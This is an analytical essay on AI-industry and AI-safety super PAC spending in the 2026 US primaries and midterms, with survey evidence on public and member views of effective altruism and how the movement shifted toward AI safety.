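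Advertisements from Leading the Future's network attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use. Bores said he had quit over the company's immigration work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own donors, co-founded Palantir and made part of his fortune from it. It is unclear whether any advertisement named effective altruism. Palantir was a more effective subject because nearly all Manhattan Democrats had an opinion about deportations, while few would have known what effective altruism was.

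On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from FEC records that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, 42% of their primary spending that year. If $8.2 million of this was against him, Public First spent about $13 million supporting him. Stan's figure for Public First is about $15 million, perhaps because it includes allied groups.

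Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores and succeeded, spending much less than his defenders did. But Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Bores had reason to say so after losing, but the spending probably did draw attention to AI.

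Bores had also warned that the attacks would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI. A super PAC can have influence well beyond the races it enters, because a state legislator considering an AI bill might change her mind if she thinks $8 million could be spent against her. Lasher's victory weakened the threat, because it showed that another supporter of AI rules could win the same primary.

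Flynn in Oregon and Bores in New York each had more than $10 million of technology money behind him and came second. Bores, though, had a legislative record and a local following before the money came. In 2026 the pro-safety groups mostly backed candidates like him, which suggests that they had learned from Flynn's campaign.

### The November results

After New York, the industry network became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

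Its largest expenditure in a contested race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Democrats took both houses of Congress by wide margins.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote for *Transformer* that the industry's groups had failed and the safety groups had "won big". He expected tougher AI legislation as a result, since members of Congress would have less to fear from the industry's money. But he thought AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim once ran communications for CEA, and the Tarbell Center publishes *Transformer*, so a reader might discount his praise for the safety groups. Those ties make his view that AI decided few races more persuasive, because it gives his own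 side less credit.

Gage's results for each group are less flattering to Public First than Hashim's summary.

| Group | Main supporters | Record in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th district |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won and four Republicans lost; one Republican senator, Pete Ricketts, won |
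| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists and donors | All six Republicans it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, California's vetoed AI-safety bill. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Hashim counted one competitive race for Leading the Future, while Gage counts three, since which races were competitive is a matter of judgement.

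The groups with perfect records set out to make AI-industry money a political liability for politicians who took it. Effective altruists worried about extinction and union members worried about jobs may want some of the same laws, but a victory for the union members is weak evidence that voters accept the effective altruists' reasons.

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let people name any issue. These results can both be true, since a voter may consider AI a major factor but another issue more important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*,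 note that more voters in the exit poll cited corruption and the cost of living, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

AI mattered in local votes on data centres, where the industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who vote against a data centre may, though, be thinking about electricity bills, water or noise.

### Why win rates say little

A super PAC can achieve almost any win rate by choosing which races to enter. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake's side advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. It spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

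Suppose a super PAC supports nine candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and one in an even race. It should expect about nine wins out of ten even if its money has no effect. Suppose another super PAC enters ten races and raises its candidates' chances from 30% to 40% in each. It should expect only four wins, a worse record than the first group's, even though its spending added one expected win and the first group's added none.

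A wave election also makes it hard to tell how much a group's spending contributed to a perfect record. If each of the six Republicans whom Tomorrow Together opposed had a 75% chance of losing without its spending, and the races were independent, all six would lose about 18% of the time. In a wave, the figure would be higher, because whatever hurts one Republican usually hurts the others. Gage likewise warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave.

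Measuring the effect of spending would require comparing similar districts with and without it, which is difficult because super PACs choose districts for reasons that also affect the result. The New York primary is a little more informative than most of November's races because it had no contest between the parties. Even so, Bores might have lost by more without Public First, or won if both networks had stayed away.

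### Whether pro-safety money is also technology money

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic in the same category as OpenAI, Andreessen and Horowitz. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms. It objects to this spending because the donors have a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. On this view, a primary in which both sides depend on AI money is a bad way to choose a member of Congress, whichever side has the better policy.

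Anthropic anticipated this criticism when it announced the first gift, saying that good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It wants transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to spare small companies the burden. In July it went further, saying that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a law could stop Anthropic's own products, so this is a better answer than most companies can give when they ask for regulation. But Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt its Chinese competitors.

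Defenders of Public First add that it was responding to Leading the Future, and that if it had stayed out, the only AI money in the New York race would have been spent against Bores. This is a fair defence of spending something, but a weaker defence of outspending the other side by more than half in that race. It also doesn't address Campaign Legal Center's main complaint, about how much a few rich donors can decide. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

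Neither network has been very open about its money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's reporting, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not publish its donors. Public First Action could publish its own donor list without a change in the law, and voters could then see how much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in an AI company.

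## What surveys show about reputation, and how the movement changed its strategy

Hardly any of the Americans who saw those election advertisements could have explained what effective altruism is. Rethink Priorities, which also runs the EA Survey, has polled the general public about the movement since 2022. It estimated that roughly 1–3% of adults really knew about it, both before and after FTX collapsed. The collapse did more damage inside the movement, where satisfaction and trust fell and many members stopped using its name.

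### What the public knows and thinks

"Effective altruism" consists of two ordinary words, so many people think they have heard of it when they have not. To check for this, Rethink Priorities showed about 5,600 adults a list of terms in early 2025 and asked which they had heard of. It estimated that 12% of adults would pick effective altruism, but 8% picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Respondents who said they understood effective altruism then had to explain it, and the researchers threw out copied definitions. To pass the stricter of two tests, a respondent had to mention either a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or a person or scandal connected with the movement.

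| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claimed to know effective altruism | Showed that they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022, before FTX's collapse | 6,130 | 19% | 2.6%, probably still too high |
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | Not tested |
| October 2023 | Not stated | 16% | 1–3% |
| February to April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% |

The 2022 baseline comes from *How many people have heard of effective altruism*. Rethink Priorities surveyed another 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, and they knew about as little about effective altruism as those surveyed in 2025. FTX's collapse did not make the movement noticeably better known, even though the collapse was front-page news for months.

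YouGov also reported that 81% of the people who said they were familiar with effective altruism approved of it. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) that the 22% familiarity figure was very unlikely to be right. If only 3% of YouGov's 1,000 respondents knew the movement, about 190 of the 220 who claimed to know it were reacting to a pleasant-sounding phrase. About 178 of the 220 approved, so the poll could have produced the same result even if all 30 people who knew the movement had disliked it.

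Approval is lower among people who pass the tests, but still high. In the 2025 survey, 65–70% of them had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. These percentages are based on only about 60 to 110 people, or 1–2% of the 5,600 surveyed. With 60 respondents, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

FTX probably turned some people against effective altruism. Among people who knew of effective altruism, those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from the rest. In one survey, nine people mentioned FTX when they explained effective altruism. All nine disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of the respondents who did. But people who remember FTX are likely to follow news about technology and finance, so they may have had other reasons for their opinion.

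Most people never connected effective altruism with FTX. Researchers surveyed university students in the winter after FTX collapsed, and only 13 of the 233 who had come across effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. By early 2025, only 16% of American adults recognised FTX's name, down from 19% in 2024.

Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who had never heard of it and asked what they thought. The description was of a community that looks for the best ways to help others, uses evidence to find them, and mostly supports work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In 2025, 57% responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The description is accurate but friendly, and one that mentioned billionaire donors and shrimp welfare would probably have drawn a less positive response.

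The response was slightly less positive than in 2024, with the largest drops among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Half of Republicans liked the idea, compared with 67% of Democrats. Sacks and Hegseth had not yet attacked the movement, so they can't have caused the drop. They may have chosen a target that Republican voters already viewed less favourably.

In October 2026 Singer cited *The Economist* for the claim that effective altruism has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. He gave no percentage, sample size or survey question. The claim is plausible, since it agrees with the 65–70% that Rethink Priorities found, but Singer misuses it by contrasting it with Donald Trump's net approval of −26%, which measures opinion across the whole country. People who know the tenets of a little-known philosophy are a tiny group, and many of them learned about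 it because it appealed to them.

National surveys also reveal little about the views of congressional staff, AI researchers and journalists, whose opinions matter far more to an AI-safety group than the average adult's. After FTX failed, some effective altruists heard that people in policy had reacted especially badly to its collapse, but a sample of 5,600 adults contains too few people in policy to check whether this was true.

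### What members think

Members' opinions changed more. The 2022 EA Survey was running when FTX collapsed, and 951 people rated their satisfaction with the community both before and after. Ratings fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Two-thirds of the falls were by one point on a ten-point scale. The collapse lowered average satisfaction by half a point to one point, though most members remained satisfied. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Some members complained that these leaders had stopped communicating, citing legal reasons, just when people wanted to hear from them.

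A smaller survey of 398 members a year later found little sign of a rebound. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 soon after the collapse. Over the year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. On leadership, 41% agreed that the movement had a leadership vacuum, while 22% disagreed. Most respondents still trusted CEA, but clearly less than they trusted 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy.

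By then, more dissatisfied respondents cited the movement's choice of causes than cited FTX. Of the 304 people who explained their dissatisfaction, 22% named the choice of causes, and 16% specifically thought the movement paid too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. FTX was named as a very important reason by 13%, and the OpenAI board crisis, which had happened only weeks earlier, by 4%.

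Average satisfaction in the 2024 EA Survey was 7.11, against 7.16 in 2022 and 7.26 in 2020. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable, so satisfaction seems to have returned to about its old level. But people who leave a movement seldom fill in its surveys, which can raise the average. If 1,000 members average 7.2 and the 200 unhappiest, who average 5, leave, the remaining 800 will average 7.75 although nobody has become happier. Survey turnout fell by about 40% between 2022 and 2024, so the 2024 average may be inflated in this way.

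Newer members are also more satisfied with the community. People who joined in 2024 rated it 7.55 on average, compared with 6.25 among those who joined before 2010. One likely explanation is that recent members chose the movement as it is now, while some of the earliest members joined a movement focused on poverty.

### Why publicity can bring both recruits and enemies

Awareness, approval and recruitment can move in different directions because they concern different groups of people. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 1% of them know of effective altruism and two-thirds of those like it, the movement has about 1.8 million sympathisers. Suppose hostile publicity triples awareness to 3% and cuts approval to 40%. The movement would then have about 3.2 million sympathisers, but the number of people who know of it and do not like it would have grown from 0.9 million to 4.9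 million.

This reputation could work very well for a movement that wants a few thousand recruits a year but might be disastrous for an AI-safety group that needs votes in Congress. That difference explains much of the disagreement over whether to use the movement's name.

Recruitment also depends on outreach. Local groups, conferences and book giveaways cost money, and FTX's collapse removed a major donor and damaged the movement's reputation at the same time. If fewer people joined in 2023, a smaller outreach budget could have contributed as much as bad publicity.

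### Principles, AI, or both

CEA chose to keep promoting effective altruism as a way of thinking instead of promoting one cause. Zachary Robinson called this a "principles-first" approach in 2024 and named four core principles:

- Scope sensitivity: helping a thousand people matters much more than helping ten.
- Impartiality: a person's wellbeing counts equally wherever and whenever they live.
- Recognition of trade-offs: money and time spent on one good thing are not available for another.
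- Scout mindset: trying to find out what is true, even when it is unwelcome.

People who join because they accept these principles can move to another cause when the evidence changes, while those who join to work on AI may have no reason to stay in the movement if another problem is shown to be more urgent. However, someone convinced that dangerous AI is five years away will think that teaching students to compare causes is too slow.

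80,000 Hours came much closer to that view. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well, because such systems might exist by 2030. It kept its older articles on other causes but planned to put most of its new effort into AI. The decision affected the whole movement because 80,000 Hours had long been one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism. A student who goes there for career advice now gets much less help in choosing between work on malaria, animal welfare and AI.

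In an October 2025 essay on the EA Forum, William MacAskill argued that effective altruism should continue working on global health, animals and AI safety, but also take on neglected questions raised by advanced AI. He rejected both the idea that it was a legacy movement that should fade away as AI safety grew and the idea that it should return to global health and animals. His examples of neglected questions included the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give their models, the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and the rules for claiming resources in space. He thought such questions suited people who follow arguments wherever they lead and change their minds quickly.

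Some longstanding supporters think this takes the movement even further from what attracted them to it. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, a person who took the Giving What We Can pledge in its first years and later helped run a student group argues that MacAskill's "AGI preparedness" is mostly a new name for AI safety, just as longtermism was mostly a new name for older work on existential risk. The writer also asks why anyone should write laws for space now, when a well-behaved superhuman AI could write better ones later.

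The charge of rebranding is only partly right. An AI that obeys its owners perfectly is safe in the usual sense, but it could still help them take over a country, so preventing that is a separate problem. The objection about space is stronger. The possible reply that the first claims on resources may be hard to undo depends on several guesses about technology that nobody has built. The former organiser thinks GiveWell is an exception to the decline, with standards as high as ever.

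### Dropping the name

By the beginning of 2024, many members had stopped using the movement's name. In the survey of 398 members, 31% said they no longer referred to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting it, and only 6% had stopped permanently. These people had mostly kept their views but changed what they said in public. Some local and university groups became AI-safety clubs, and others took neutral names. By the time Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from the movement in 2025, doing so had become common.

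People who want AI-safety organisations to distance themselves from effective altruism can point out that the name does little to help them. Most Americans already see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, but perhaps 1% or 2% know what effective altruism is. An organisation that uses the label gains few supporters and gets drawn into arguments about FTX and shrimp welfare. It may also put off Republicans, whose votes it will probably need. Many people who test AI models for a living have no opinion on how to compare charities, so calling them effective altruists would be inaccurate.

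The policy seems to have worked in some respects. One effective altruist who thinks the trend is dangerous still concedes that AI organisations founded by people in the movement have attracted better staff, made more connections and gained influence, partly by becoming more moderate.

That critic argues that people who hide their goals for long enough may lose them. For example, an organisation might work on a fashionable question to gain respect, hire people who care about that question, and later find that few of its staff want to work on extinction risk. Another effective altruist added that influence can become a goal in itself, because there is always more to gain and no obvious time to start using it. Staff who once won their friends' respect by preventing catastrophes may also come to win it by getting meetings with important officials.

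The evidence for this drift is thin but worth taking seriously. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety, and its most accessible reading on AI's dangers covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before catastrophe. The critic had met several people who finished the course without seeming to know that existential risk was a concern. The critic also described a retreat held by a renamed local group, where three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian. Before 2023, the critic would have expected around 70%. The critic says this story is partly fictionalised, so it is not reliable data.

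The evidence is somewhat better that the turn to AI strains the movement's other causes. In the 2024 EA Survey, members who gave AI risk a higher priority were more satisfied with the community. Satisfaction was highest among those who gave global health a middling priority and lower among those who gave it top priority. People devoted to global health may therefore be more likely to leave. Global health has not run out of money, though, given Coefficient's much larger allocation to GiveWell's programmes for 2026.

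Organisations that distance themselves from effective altruism can also look evasive. Grant records, old blog posts and marriages are easy to find, and they make a better story when a reporter finds them after a denial than when the organisation has disclosed them on its own website. Avoiding the label did not spare AI-safety groups from the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Sacks included them in his "Doomer Industrial Complex" because of who funded them, regardless of what they called themselves, although they might have fared even worse if they had used the label proudly.

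An organisation can reduce this problem without putting "effective altruism" in its name. It can list its funders and its leaders' connections, and say which of the movement's ideas it accepts. It may lose a few allies by doing so, but critics will have nothing to expose.

CEA took the more open approach in 2026. Robinson told AFP that the attacks were a chance to explain the movement because "people are curious to learn about us now", eNCA reported. He said its ideas were strange enough that people could misunderstand them in good faith. He also insisted that effective altruism was not the same as AI safety, although AI safety got the most emphasis. This was a clear change from the months after FTX failed, when members complained of silence.

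Speaking up is harder for a movement without a leader. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP he was glad that effective altruism had none, but admitted that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told". In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) made a similar complaint in October, that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority. Many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone, but few were saying so.

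### How much of this criticism caused

OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so any comparison of the movement before and after FTX also compares it before and after AI became a common topic of conversation. The two events pushed the movement in similar directions, because FTX's collapse made it embarrassing to mention while ChatGPT's release made AI safety a respectable career.

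Faster AI progress is a good reason to work on AI, so it is the more likely cause where people changed their work. It doesn't explain why people would stop saying "effective altruism", so reputation is the more likely cause where they changed only their vocabulary.

| Change | When | Reason given or likely | How far criticism explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members stop saying "EA" | By January 2024 | FTX and later scandals | Mostly |
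| CEA restates its principles-first approach | 2024 | Keep the movement open to several causes | A little, because the approach was older |
| 80,000 Hours turns to AI | March 2025 | Powerful AI may come by 2030 | Very little |
| MacAskill's essay | October 2025 | AI progress, and talk of the movement fading | Partly |
| Groups take neutral or AI-related names | Mainly since 2023 | Wider alliances, and a focus on AI | Partly |
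| CEA speaks more openly | 2026 | Public curiosity after the attacks | Mostly |

80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI in 2025 is the clearest case of a change that was probably not meant to avoid criticism. AI is the cause that critics attack most, and 80,000 Hours had ranked it as the most pressing problem for years before FTX collapsed. Funding could have influenced the decision, since Coefficient Giving's AI-safety commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. But Coefficient also expected powerful AI soon, so that expectation may explain both the funding and the decision.

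MacAskill was influenced by criticism from people inside the movement who had begun to treat it as finished. Sacks's attack on Anthropic that October can't have prompted his essay, because MacAskill adapted it from a memo for an earlier meeting of people who run effective altruist organisations.

Reputation's role is hardest to judge in the groups that changed their names. A university club that teaches only AI safety has good reason to call itself an AI-safety club, because the name is accurate. A club that still teaches the full range of causes under a neutral name more likely changed it because of reputation. Nobody seems to have counted how many groups there are of each kind. Open Philanthropy fits neither description, because its old name never mentioned effective altruism and it said it changed its name because it was looking for other donors.

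### Whether the movement has recovered

"We're on an up right now," Robinson told AFP in November 2026. He cited attendance at the EA Global conference in New York the month before, but AFP's article gives no attendance figure.

Participation in CEA's programmes provides better evidence. It fell "moderately" in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Whether that growth made up the loss depends on what "moderately" means. Using the midpoint of 22.5% for 2025, participation would have ended the year about 1% below its 2022 level if it had fallen by 10% in each of the two previous years. It would have ended about 11% below if it had fallen by 15% a year, and about 11% above if it had fallen by 5% a year. Robinson is right that the direction has changed, but participation may only have returned to its 2022 level.

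More than 11,000 people have taken the Giving What We Can pledge since 2009, an average of about 650 a year. This total is less informative than it seems, because it would have kept rising even if new pledges had fallen by half after FTX collapsed. A proper test would use the number of new pledges each year and the share of older members who still give.

Funding has recovered the most. Coefficient's AI-safety commitments rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025, more than the FTX Future Fund had committed in total by September 2022. GiveWell's grants are also growing quickly. But one couple's decisions account for much of this growth, and more funding doesn't necessarily mean the movement is more popular. The rise in earning to give between the 2022 and 2024 EA Surveys is a better sign of commitment among ordinary members, though it comes from a smaller group of respondents.

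CEA's growth in 2025 came before the administration's heaviest attacks, so it can't show whether those attacks attracted people or put them off. The New York conference took place about a month after the Pentagon's slogan, and its good attendance suggests at least that the attacks did not frighten members away, though many attendees had probably made their plans before the slogan appeared.
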